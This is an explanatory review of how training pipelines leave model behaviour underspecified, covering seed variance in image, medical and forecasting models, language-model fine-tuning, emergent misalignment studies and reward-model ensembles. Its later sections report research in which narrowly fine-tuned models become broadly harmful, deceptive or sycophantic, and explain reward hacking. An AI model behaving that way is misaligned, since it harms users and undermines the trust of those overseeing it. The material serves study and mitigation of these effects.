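The ResNet-50 copies' scores had a standard deviation about 22 times as large on pixelated images as on undamaged ones. D'Amour and Heller describe the variation on some of these tests as orders of magnitude larger. That is accurate for the variance, the square of the standard deviation, which is nearly 500 times as large. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 copies should differ by about 11 points. All 50 handle pixelated images badly, though, so the experiment is more useful for showing that the differences between copies are arbitrary than for finding a usable model.

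How much accuracy varies between copies also depends heavily on the type of damage. Brightness changes added little variation, and a copy that did well on one type of damage could be mediocre on another. Within each set of copies, accuracy on undamaged images was not clearly correlated with accuracy on damaged ones.

Pretraining on a large image collection raised accuracy on every test and reduced the spread between copies on pixelated images, but the BiT copies varied more than the ResNet-50 copies when the contrast changed. The 30 BiT copies shared their pretrained weights and differed only in the randomness of the final training stage, so the experiment did not measure any variation that a second pretraining run would have added.

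ObjectNet, a more natural test than digital damage, consists of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, such as a chair lying on its side. The spread on ObjectNet was only about twice the ImageNet spread for ResNet-50 and five times for BiT. Held-out accuracy also predicted performance on ObjectNet somewhat better than performance on the damaged images.

### Medical and genetic predictors

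Researchers trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, leaving one type of camera out of the training data. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen diseased eye a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. The copies performed about equally on the ordinary test, but their AUC varied more on photographs from the unseen camera type than that test would suggest. A similar experiment with photographs of skin conditions found variation between skin types, which is a fairness issue.

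Both were research pipelines, and the team had deliberately validated them only on randomly held-out data. As D'Amour and Heller point out, medical reporting guidelines have long included external validation, which means testing a model on data from elsewhere. The result supports that practice, but it does not show how often approved medical products fail.

Another pipeline predicted acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, from electronic health records. These records contain physiological signals, such as the concentration of a substance in the blood, and operational signals, such as which tests the staff ordered and at what time of day. The timing helps to predict illness because a doctor who suspects a problem may order extra tests at an unusual hour. But it also depends on the hospital's routine, which may be different at another hospital.

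The team trained 15 models, using five seeds for each of three types of recurrent network, which reads a patient's history step by step. The models had similar held-out scores. The researchers then shifted the recorded times of the tests and, separately, cut the laboratory results to a basic panel. The models' performance varied more under these changes because they relied on the operational signals to different degrees. Some of that variation may come from the type of network rather than the seed. The edited records also only roughly imitate another hospital, where the patients and the reasons for testing would differ too. Removing the timestamps is a possible remedy, but it would discard any medical information they carry.

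The genetic experiment involved no neural network. A polygenic risk score predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants:

score = b₁g₁ + b₂g₂ + … + b_m g_m

where each g is the number of copies of a variant that a person carries (0, 1 or 2) and each b is an estimated effect. The pipeline sorts the variants into clusters that tend to be inherited together and keeps one representative of each. The team built 1,000 scores for pressure inside the eye by choosing different representatives. They then tested the scores on participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study.

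Suppose one variant in a cluster affects eye pressure, but the pipeline keeps its neighbour instead. If the two have a correlation of 0.98 in the training population, the neighbour explains 0.98², or 96%, of the variance that the real variant explains, so data from that population alone provide almost no basis for choosing the right one. In a population where their correlation is only 0.6, the neighbour explains 36%.

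Across the 1,000 scores, performance on British participants had a correlation of only 0.135 (0.018 when squared) with performance on participants the study labels "non-British". How well a score performs on British participants is therefore almost no help in choosing one for the other group. The "non-British" group includes people of varied ancestry, and the best choice of variants may well differ among them too.

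### Equal average error, different forecasts

Albini, Mishra and colleagues (2026) extended the evidence to forecasting in *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity*. They trained models of 19 neural architectures on 11 datasets, with ten seeds and several settings for each architecture, and kept every model with a validation error within 5% of the best. They measured error as a model's average absolute error divided by that of a naive forecast, which repeats earlier values.

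Forecasts with the same average error can have different shapes. Suppose the true value on each of the next two days is 10. One model predicts 9 and then 11, and another predicts 11 and then 9. Both are off by 1 each day, but the first forecasts a rise and the second a fall. Even comparing the size of their errors day by day would not distinguish them.

Albini and colleagues found that such conflicts are common. At a typical starting point, some pair of near-optimal models moved in opposite directions on 84% of steps. This figure exaggerates ordinary disagreement because it is based on the most extreme pair at each starting point and the worst case over the forecasts, their successive revisions and their errors. A more moderate measure, the share of models that oppose the majority direction at a given step, averaged about 20% across the datasets.

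In one forecast of the price of Bitcoin over the following week, 75 of 173 models predicted a rise and 98 a fall. This split is unsurprising because the price is so hard to predict: the best Bitcoin models had an average error 2.67 times the naive yardstick. Disagreements about electricity demand matter more, because demand is much easier to forecast, with errors below half of the yardstick. For one day in Queensland, 165 of 332 models placed the peak in demand that evening and 167 the following morning. The two peaks may have been almost equally high, in which case a tiny difference would be enough to move the maximum. In New South Wales, the models disagreed about how much demand would rise to its peak, with predictions ranging from 1.2 to 10.9 times the naive yardstick.

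The researchers measured the breadth of a set of near-optimal models, which is wide enough to affect when a grid operator would need extra capacity. The pool mixes architectures, settings and seeds, so it doesn't isolate the effect of retraining one pipeline. The researchers also didn't deliberately shift the test data.

A longer lead time can also be a new condition. In a chaotic system, a small gap δ between two forecasts grows to about δe^(λk) after k hours, until it reaches the system's normal range. With a growth rate λ of 0.1 per hour, the gap is 1.8 times its original size after six hours and 11 times after 24. *Horizon-Constrained Rashomon Sets for Chaotic Forecasting* (Kale, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with wind power, where models that are equally accurate six hours ahead may diverge at 24 hours.

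Kale and colleagues also offer a proof that the number of near-optimal models shrinks exponentially as the lead time grows. In one step, they assume that two forecasts far apart must have different losses. This is false in general, because one forecast can be too high by the same amount as the other is too low. Forecasts in chaotic systems are well known to diverge, but the claim that the number of near-optimal models shrinks needs a better argument.

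### Could small test sets produce the spread?

A test set is a finite sample, so equally good models will usually get different scores. Suppose that a fraction eᵢ of the copies get example i wrong, and that errors on different examples are independent from one run to the next. The variance of the measured error rate between runs is then

(1/n²) Σᵢ eᵢ(1 − eᵢ)

for n test examples. If the average error is e, this can be at most e(1 − e)/n.

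With 50,000 pixelated images and an average error of about 80%, sampling noise could produce a standard deviation of at most 0.18 points. The observed standard deviation was 2.4 points, so sampling noise does not explain it. The spread of 0.11 points on the undamaged images is below the corresponding limit of 0.19 and could be mostly noise.

The ObjectNet result is harder to judge. ObjectNet has about 18,600 images in categories it shares with ImageNet, which puts the limit on the noise at 0.32 points for ResNet-50. The observed spread was 0.2 points, below that limit. But the limit is generous because it is calculated as if every image were equally hard. Nearly all copies agree on many of the images, and those images contribute little noise.

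D'Amour and colleagues therefore used a permutation test. For each image, the test counts how many copies were wrong, then assigns that number of errors to copies at random. This preserves each image's difficulty but removes any tendency for one copy to be better than another. Repeating the shuffle many times shows how much spread luck alone would produce. On ObjectNet, the actual spread was unusually large compared with the shuffled ones for both types of network, which indicates a small but real effect. On ImageNet, the actual spread was typical of the shuffled ones.

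For the retinal models, the team used a z-test, which divides a difference by its standard error. If a difference of 2 points has a standard error of 0.5, z is 4, and a value that large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tries. The standard error grows as the number of images falls, so the test accounts for a small sample from the new camera.

Neither test makes up for a small number of training runs. With ten copies and bell-shaped scores, the true standard deviation could plausibly be between 0.7 and 1.8 times the measured one. The retinal experiment also had only one unseen type of camera. It is good evidence that the seed can matter for a new camera, but a poor guide to how much it will matter for the next one.

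### How much run-to-run variance is real?

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) challenges concerns about the effect of random seeds. Jordan trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 60,000 times with different seeds. Average accuracy on the 10,000 test images was 94.42%, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points.

To test whether a lucky run would also do well on other images, Jordan split the test images into two halves. The runs in the top quarter on the first half averaged only 0.02 points higher than the other runs on the second half. The best run on the first half was not above average on the second.

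The formula for independent errors explains why. It predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points for these runs, and the observed value was 0.149. Subtracting the predicted variance from the observed one leaves an estimate of the real variance in accuracy:

0.149² − 0.145² ≈ 0.0012

The square root is about 0.03 points. Jordan's more exact figure is 0.033, and the figure for 1,000 ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet is 0.034. So the networks trained from different seeds all performed almost equally well on new data from the same source.

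Results on individual images show that the networks' errors are independent. Of the 60,000 networks, 36.2% classified one particular test image correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the errors are independent, 21.97% of the networks (0.362 × 0.607) should get both right. The actual share was 21.83%.

Equal accuracy does not mean that the runs make the same predictions. Consider a problem with two classes, and let q be the share of runs that answer "yes" for some input. Jordan uses an empirical regularity called calibration: among the inputs with a given q, the correct answer is "yes" for about a fraction q. A randomly chosen run is then wrong with probability

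q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

which is also the probability that two runs disagree. Averaged over all inputs, the error rate equals the disagreement rate, and a version of the result holds for more than two classes. At 94.42% accuracy, two runs should therefore disagree on about 5.6% of images. That variation is harmless to someone who cares only about the average. It matters to a person whose case is one of those on which the runs disagree.

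Jordan's conclusion depends on stable training. With 4 passes through the data instead of 64, the real standard deviation was about 0.52 points. Doubling the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, increased the estimated real variance fivefold but raised the measured spread only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, so a developer looking at raw test scores could easily miss the change. BERT-Large, a language model, was another exception. When Jordan trained it further on a small dataset, its real standard deviation was 2.08 points, compared with 0.21 for the smaller BERT-Base.

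Distribution shift is the most important exception here. Jordan tested the 1,000 ImageNet networks on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of the same categories. The real standard deviation in accuracy was 0.257 points, about seven and a half times as large as on ordinary ImageNet. Two other shifted test sets also showed clear excess variance. On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set meant to resemble the original, the standard deviation was only 0.071 points. Jordan did not find out why variance appears together with distribution shift.

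This supports the central claim of the Google study with far more training runs, although the effect on drawings is small. A group of 50 networks would typically include a pair whose accuracy on drawings differs by just over a percentage point. The large spread on pixelated images is at the upper end of what researchers have measured for image classifiers and is not typical.

Jordan's calculation also suggests that the missing correlation between held-out and stress-test scores is only weak evidence that real accuracy and robustness are unrelated among the ResNet-50 copies. If these copies, like the ResNet-18 ones, have a real standard deviation of about 0.034 points on ImageNet, then only about a tenth of the variance in their measured accuracy is real, since (0.034/0.11)² ≈ 0.1. Even if real accuracy determined robustness perfectly, the measured scores would show a correlation of only about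 0.3, which is barely distinguishable from zero with 50 copies. In practice, a developer still cannot use held-out scores to choose a robust copy, because only the measured scores are available.

### Accuracy on the line

Another objection comes from comparing many different models. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely observed pattern in which models with higher held-out accuracy also have higher accuracy on shifted data. The pattern is called "accuracy on the line" because, when the two accuracies are plotted against each other on a suitable scale, the models often fall close to a straight line. If the pattern holds generally, developers can improve robustness just by improving held-out accuracy.

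The pattern is compatible with wide variation among near-equal models. Suppose that accuracy under shift rises by 0.9 points for every point of held-out accuracy, with a scatter of 2.4 points around the line. In a varied collection of models whose held-out accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points, the correlation is

9/√(9² + 2.4²) ≈ 0.97

Among copies of one model, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, it is

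0.09/√(0.09² + 2.4²) ≈ 0.04

The line and the scatter are the same in both cases. Replacing a weak model with a much stronger one will very probably help under shift. This is consistent with the table of image results, where BiT did better than ResNet-50 on every test. However, the line does not help choose among models that are already about equally accurate.

Sanyal and colleagues show that noisy data and nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the correct label, can together make models with higher held-out accuracy do worse under shift, reversing the usual relationship. They also prove a lower bound on a linear classifier's error under shift, which depends on the noise and the nuisance features.

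To fit mislabelled examples, a model must distinguish them from their correctly labelled neighbours, and it can use irrelevant features to do so. These features can then cause errors when conditions change. Suppose the model gives a weight of 0.01 to each of 1,000 such features. If the features vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, together they typically change the score by about 0.03, which hardly affects the held-out test results. If a new measuring device raises each feature by 0.2, the score moves by 2, which could overturn most decisions.

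Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that the linear relationship between held-out accuracy and accuracy under shift can result from pooling different kinds of examples. Suppose each extra point of held-out accuracy raises accuracy by one point on four fifths of the shifted data but lowers it by one point on the remaining fifth. Pooled accuracy under shift still rises by 0.6 points, so the average hides the failure on that fifth.

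Salaudeen and colleagues developed OODSelect, a method that searches existing benchmarks for subsets on which models with higher accuracy on held-out data from the training setting have lower accuracy under shift. According to MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, they trained thousands of models on data from one setting and looked for examples from a second setting that the most accurate models got wrong. They found coherent subsets of this kind, which in some benchmarks made up more than half of the shifted test set.

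A search of this kind will tend to find some bad examples even if no shortcut is involved, because some images are hard or mislabelled. The researchers tried to guard against this by separating out the examples that models misclassified most often. The images within each group also share content, which is further evidence that the groups are not an accident of selection. A positive average trend therefore gives little assurance about any particular group, though the result does not establish what share of real deployments would encounter the harmful cases.

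*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2026) notes that on many popular benchmarks, ordinary training on average loss does at least as well under distribution shift as methods designed for robustness. The paper attributes this to the benchmarks' data, which leave out the changes in shortcuts that would harm an ordinary model. If so, good results on these benchmarks don't show that relying on shortcuts is harmless.

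Keeping only the benchmarks where accuracy on shifted data does not rise in line with accuracy on the original data would exaggerate how often shortcuts fail. Which shifted data to use depends on the conditions the model will meet. For example, photographs from a new country would not reveal that a bird classifier relies on the background unless they showed birds in unfamiliar settings.

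## Language models: what pretraining, fine-tuning and preference data leave open

Developers first pretrain a language model on a large body of text, then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples. Many then train it on people's preferences between pairs of answers. Each stage has its own objective and starts from the weights the previous stage produced, so a choice left open early on can affect every later stage.

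### Pretraining with different seeds

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The pretraining loss is the average of −log q(s), where q(s) is the probability that the model gave to the token s that actually came next. If p is the true distribution of the next token in some context, the expected loss is a fixed amount, the entropy of p, plus

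KL(p‖q) = Σ p(s) log(p(s)/q(s))

This second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero only when q equals p. If a model could match p in every context and trained on unlimited text until the loss reached its minimum, it would end with the same probabilities whatever the seed. Real training falls short of this because most long passages occur only once in the data and the optimiser stops before the minimum.

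*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) examines how much the seed matters in practice by comparing 50 pretraining runs, with ten seeds for each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters (adjustable weights). All the runs used the same 300-billion-token collection of English documents, and the seed determined the starting weights and the make-up of the batches.

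Among models of the same size, accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar across seeds, except in two of the ten runs of the largest model. Training loss jumped suddenly in both of those runs and in no others. A developer watching the loss would have noticed the jumps, so the two exceptions reflect unstable training more than underspecification.

Individual answers varied more than accuracy did. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance:

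κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

From about step 10,000 to the end of training at step 143,000, κ between seeds stayed near 0.5. If two runs would agree by chance on a quarter of four-option questions, a κ of 0.5 means they give the same answer to 62.5% of them. This disagreement is less alarming than it sounds because models this small get many of the questions wrong, and runs that are close to guessing will often choose different answers.

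Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, directly measured the KL divergence between these models' predictions, using five seeds per size. For about the first 16 steps, all the models give nearly equal probability to every token. Between steps 16 and 256, their predictions become more alike as they all learn how common each token is while mostly ignoring the context. They then start to use the context in different ways, and their predictions diverge sharply until about step 2,000. After that, the larger models' predictions slowly converge again.

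The loss fell throughout, even while the models' predictions were diverging from each other. To see how this can happen, suppose three tokens have true probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and two models both start by giving each token 1/3. Each model's divergence from the truth is 0.15, and their divergence from each other is zero. Later one model predicts 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the other predicts 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Each model's divergence from the truth has fallen to 0.05, but their divergence from each other has risen to 0.21.

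### Does scale shrink the problem?

Increasing model size probably makes separately trained language models more alike on ordinary text. In the study by Fehlauer and colleagues, the larger models reconverged faster, while the smallest ended training about as far apart as they had started. A model with more capacity can match the true distribution more closely, and any two models that match it closely must also be close to each other.

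However, the evidence covers only models with up to 410 million parameters. DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model that researchers were fine-tuning in 2026, has 671 billion, about 1,600 times as many. The models also agreed better on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of" than on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, models trained from different seeds disagreed more at the end of training than at the beginning. Rare tokens include many names and technical terms, so models that agree well on average could still disagree about facts.

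Increasing scale also does not determine how a language model responds to prompts unlike its training text. McCormick's argument about predictors that agree wherever data occur applies to language models of any size, so two models could assign identical probabilities to all ordinary text and still respond differently to an unusual request.

### One hundred copies of BERT

Fine-tuning usually involves far less data than pretraining, so the random seed can matter more. The classic demonstration used BERT, a Google language model from 2018 that learns by filling in hidden words. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and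 the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT.

Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out examples from MNLI, the dataset used for training. McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, which is designed to expose models that rely on superficial cues. One type of HANS example swaps the subject and object. For instance, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%. HANS has 1,000 examples of each type, so sampling noise alone would give a standard deviation of at most 1.6 percentage points.

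Two rules explain most of the result. A copy can use the grammar to determine who did what to whom, or it can answer "follows" whenever the second sentence reuses words from the first. The second rule is usually right on MNLI, so training does little to correct it. Accuracy varied most, from 5% to 55%, on HANS pairs whose second sentence reorders words from the first but does not follow from it. Guessing would score 50%, so even the best copies handled the grammar of these pairs poorly. The copies were fairly consistent on the other five main categories.

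Juneja and colleagues later found that the copies relying on word overlap and the more successful ones lie in separate low-loss regions, according to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023). Small random differences at the start of fine-tuning were apparently enough to send a copy into one region or the other.

Ordinary validation can detect some of the variation between fine-tuning runs. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each. For the smaller model, choosing the 15% of seeds with the best validation scores raised test accuracy by only 0.09 points over the average. For the larger, less stable model, validation scores predicted test scores better, so validation could weed out bad runs. Validation could not separate the copies in McCoy's experiment in this way, because their MNLI scores were nearly equal.

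Models with nearly equal scores can also give different answers on ordinary test data. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the standard deviation in accuracy was only 0.24 points, but two runs gave different answers to about 5% of the questions.

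Fine-tuned copies still disagree less often than their error rates would suggest. Among image networks trained from scratch, Jordan found that two runs disagree about as often as a single run is wrong. The BoolQ runs were wrong on 15% of questions but disagreed on only 5%, and the BERT copies were wrong on about 16% of MNLI examples but disagreed on 6.9%. The copies evidently share many of their mistakes. Some of these mistakes come from wrong labels in the test data, and others probably come from the shared pretrained weights. If so, varying only the fine-tuning seed reveals just part of what the whole pipeline leaves open.

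### Narrow training data and emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also leave open how far a new behaviour should spread. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of code with security flaws. The model wrote insecure code, as the training data required, but it also gave harmful or hostile answers to some questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an increase in misaligned behaviour that fine-tuning causes outside the training domain and that reflects more than a loss of ability.

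The fine-tuning loss depends only on the model's answers to the training prompts. A model that writes insecure code and is otherwise unchanged can therefore have the same loss as one that behaves badly everywhere. Betley and colleagues also ran a control in which the prompts presented the same code as material for a security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026). This result suggests that the model responds to what the examples imply about their author as well as to the code itself.

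Even in the original experiment, only 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that the researchers had selected, and only 6% on 48 questions that they had fixed in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code with two seeds each and compared them with versions trained on secure code. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, were significantly more misaligned than their secure-code versions with both seeds. Three others were significantly more misaligned with only one seed. For Llama-3.1-70B, the gap between the two versions on a ten-point scale was 0.99 with one seed, which was not significant, and 2.06 with the other. Two seeds are too few to estimate how much results vary, but a developer who trained this model once could have concluded either that insecure code made it more misaligned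 or that it had no significant effect.

By contrast, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports the effect in three model families and in models as small as half a billion parameters. Differences in the training data may explain much of the conflict. The smaller models learned from bad medical advice, risky financial advice and similar material, whose format resembles the questions researchers use to test for misalignment. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, changed the format of several datasets while keeping the content, for example by rewriting medical advice as computer functions. The misalignment rate fell by 52.5% on average.

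Other superficial properties, such as answer length, also matter. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few examples of good behaviour seemed to reverse the misalignment almost at once, but much of this apparent recovery came from a difference in answer length. When the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. An experimenter who didn't check the lengths would have misjudged how lasting the effect was.

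Fine-tuned models can also have nearly the same overall misalignment rate but misbehave in very different ways. Domingues and colleagues found this when they fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and scored eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They used only one seed for each combination of model and dataset, so the study does not establish whether retraining with a different seed would change a model's scores on these behaviours.

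### The search for a better-aligned solution

If the training data fit both a narrow and a broad change, some training runs might find the narrow one. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues looked for such runs in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (June 2026). They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, varying how the learning rate rose and fell during training. Some schedules lowered the rate smoothly, and others raised it again several times, which can push a model out of one low region of the loss and into another.

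Zhang and colleagues then looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other. On the original 24 test questions, the largest advantage in alignment score was 16 to 17 points out of 100. It shrank as the number of questions grew, to between about 1.5 and 4 points with 200 or more. Even these figures are probably too high, because the largest difference among many pairs is partly due to luck. They concluded that they had found no strong alternative. In general, models with lower training loss were more misaligned.

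Such a solution may still exist despite the failed search, since all the runs started from the same model and may have shared an inductive bias. Soligo and colleagues (2026) had already compared a narrowly misaligned solution with the general one, and found the general one more efficient and more stable. Similarly, in the colour experiment by Scimeca and colleagues, ordinary training nearly always missed other solutions that fitted equally well.

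Early stopping seems to offer a way to avoid emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training and looked for the last one without significant misalignment. By that point, the models had learned 93% of the coding task on average. In five of the seven runs with emergent misalignment, stopping there kept at least 90% of the task performance.

This is compatible with the failed search because the two studies used different tolerances. Zhang and colleagues counted a run as an alternative only if its training loss was at least as low, which rules out a model stopped early because its loss is higher. A developer who can accept slightly worse performance on the task has more models to choose from, including some better-aligned ones. Schreiber and Goldstein found that early stopping separated the two effects less well for medical advice than for code, and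 a misalignment effect too small to be statistically significant may still be present.

### What the model contributes before fine-tuning

When the loss does not determine how a model generalises from its training data, the starting model has a large influence, which researchers call the model's prior. A language model's prior is far more complicated than the pretrained weights in the hospital example, but several studies have found evidence of it.

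Zhang and colleagues recorded the model's internal activations as it read each test question, before any narrow fine-tuning. From these activations they could predict 20% to 50% of the variation between questions in alignment scores after fine-tuning. The scores also correlated at about 0.3 with those of the original pretrained model, which had received no safety training. So the earlier model partly determines where misalignment appears, but the fine-tuning data also matter.

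Li and colleagues used the activations of the model before fine-tuning to measure how far each test prompt was from the average training prompt. The closer a prompt was to that average, the more malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and maliciousness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. They averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the strongest correlation, so answers to single prompts will be harder to predict.

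Another explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a "persona", a representation the model already has of a reckless or malicious character. To test this, Nadaf gave a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model the same text twice, describing its author once as reckless and once as careful. The difference in activations defined a small set of directions, which were similar across four unrelated topics. Removing these directions from the activations during fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding them to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

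The intervention also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so it did not produce the narrow solution that Zhang and colleagues were looking for. Nadaf also found that pretraining had left the loss steeper along the persona directions than along random ones. The ease with which fine-tuning changes the persona therefore can't be explained by a flat loss, which would let a model move along those directions without raising the loss.

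Li and colleagues dispute the persona account. In one model, the directions associated with misalignment were similar for training on medical advice and training on financial advice (cosine similarity 0.77), but those for medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned. When they prompted a model to play an evil character, they found no relationship between misalignment and distance from the training data.

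These findings may conflict less than they seem to, because Nadaf extracted directions from a model before fine-tuning and Li and colleagues extracted them afterwards. A model could represent reckless authors in one way and still change differently with each dataset. Nadaf also tested only one model, and its judged answers no longer showed the contrast between insecure and educational code. Between 1.8% and 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version. Researchers still don't know why narrow training has broad effects, but these studies found that the model's state before fine-tuning helps determine the result.

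### What preference data cannot determine

Many qualities of a good answer are hard to demonstrate with examples but easy to recognise. Developers therefore ask people which of two answers they prefer and train a reward model to predict the choice. A reward model gives a score r(x, y) to an answer y to a prompt x. The usual objective comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability that someone prefers answer y₁ to y₂ at

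P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ is now the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A difference of zero gives a probability of one half, and a difference of 2 gives about 0.88. Training adjusts r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Now add to every score an amount C(x) that depends on the prompt but not on the answer. The difference between two answers becomes

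[r(x, y₁) + C(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + C(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

Every predicted probability stays the same, and so does the loss on any set of comparisons, however large. People only compare answers to the same prompt, so the data contain no information about C(x).

With complete data, C(x) is also the only thing left open. If two reward models r and r′ give the same probability for every pair of answers, they must also give the same difference in score for every pair, because σ is strictly increasing. For any reference answer y₀, we then have r′(x, y) − r′(x, y₀) = r(x, y) − r(x, y₀) for every y, so r′(x, y) equals r(x, y) plus r′(x, y₀) − r(x, y₀), which does not depend on y.

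For a single reward model, this freedom is harmless. One way to use a reward model is best-of-n selection, in which the language model writes n answers and the user receives the one with the highest score. Adding the same amount to all n scores does not change the winner. Another is reinforcement learning, which trains the language model to write answers with high scores, with a penalty of λ times its KL divergence from the original model. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, start from the known solution to this problem:

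π(y|x) = π_base(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

Here π_base is the original model and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding C(x) to the reward multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor, which cancels.

The constant does matter when developers combine several reward models. Suppose one model gives two answers scores of 1 and 3, and another gives them 2 and −1. A cautious developer takes the lower score for each answer, which gives 1 and −1, and chooses the first answer. If the second model had learned scores 10 points higher from the same preference data, 12 and 9, the lower scores would be 1 and 3, and the developer would choose the second answer.

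Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, avoid this by adding a small penalty on (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))², where y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one. The penalty pulls the sum of the two scores towards zero, which fixes the constant while still allowing any difference between them.

### Twenty-five reward models for each task

Real preference data cover only a small fraction of possible answers, so reward models can also differ in ways that affect which answer scores highest. To measure this, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained T5, a Google language model, five times at each of three sizes. They then fine-tuned each version with five random seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. In two tasks, the models learned from human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts or between a digital assistant's replies. In the third, they learned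 from individually labelled examples to judge whether a summary was consistent with its source. The table shows average held-out accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across the 25 models in brackets.

| Parameters | Reddit summaries | Assistant replies | Factual consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 65.8 (0.3) | 66.7 (0.7) | 86.7 (0.9) |
| 770 million | 69.3 (0.7) | 68.5 (0.4) | 88.3 (1.2) |
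| 3 billion | 71.4 (0.8) | 69.2 (0.6) | 91.3 (0.5) |

Although the reward models had similar accuracy, two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time when each picked the best of 16 answers. This was true on both preference tasks and at every model size. Some of these disagreements will be harmless, because several of the 16 answers may be almost equally good.

A second comparison gives stronger evidence of a problem. Eisenstein and colleagues took the answers that one reward model ranked highest and scored them with the other reward models. Models from other pretraining runs gave these answers clearly lower scores than the model that chose them. Models from the same pretraining run scored them higher than those from other runs did, which suggests that they shared some of the first model's errors. The gap persisted as the models grew from 220 million to 3 billion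 parameters.

Picking the highest-scoring answer makes such errors worse. Suppose that 16 answers are equally good and that a reward model's scores have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation s. The highest score will be about 1.77s too high on average, because it belongs to the answer that the reward model overrates most.

Reinforcement learning has the same effect, and it also trains the language model to write more of the overrated answers. Under the formula for π(y|x), overrating an answer by δ multiplies its odds against a correctly rated answer by e^(δ/λ). With δ = 0.5, the factor is 2.7 when λ is 0.5 and 148 when λ is 0.1. Exploiting such errors to gain reward is called reward hacking. As training on Reddit summaries went on, the study's reward models differed more and more in how they ranked the language model's outputs, especially when the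 penalty was weak.

### Why ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not end it

If reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should cancel some of them. Let the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. The average of k models then has an error variance of

s²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

If the models' errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), using five models reduces the overrating of the best of 16 answers from 1.77s to 0.79s. With ρ = 0.5, five models reduce it only to 1.37s, and even an unlimited number would leave 1.25s. An ensemble helps more when its members make different errors, so one whose members come from separate pretraining runs should work better than one that varies only the fine-tuning seed.

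Eisenstein and colleagues compared Reddit summaries selected by their largest reward models with ordinary outputs of the language model. An even larger reward model rated the selected summary higher 85.3% of the time when a single reward model had selected it, 87.3% for an ensemble of five fine-tuning seeds, and 90% for an ensemble of five pretraining seeds. Because this judge had trained on the same preference data and might share the ensembles' errors, the researchers also used a separate language model as a judge. It also preferred the ensembles' selections to those of single models.

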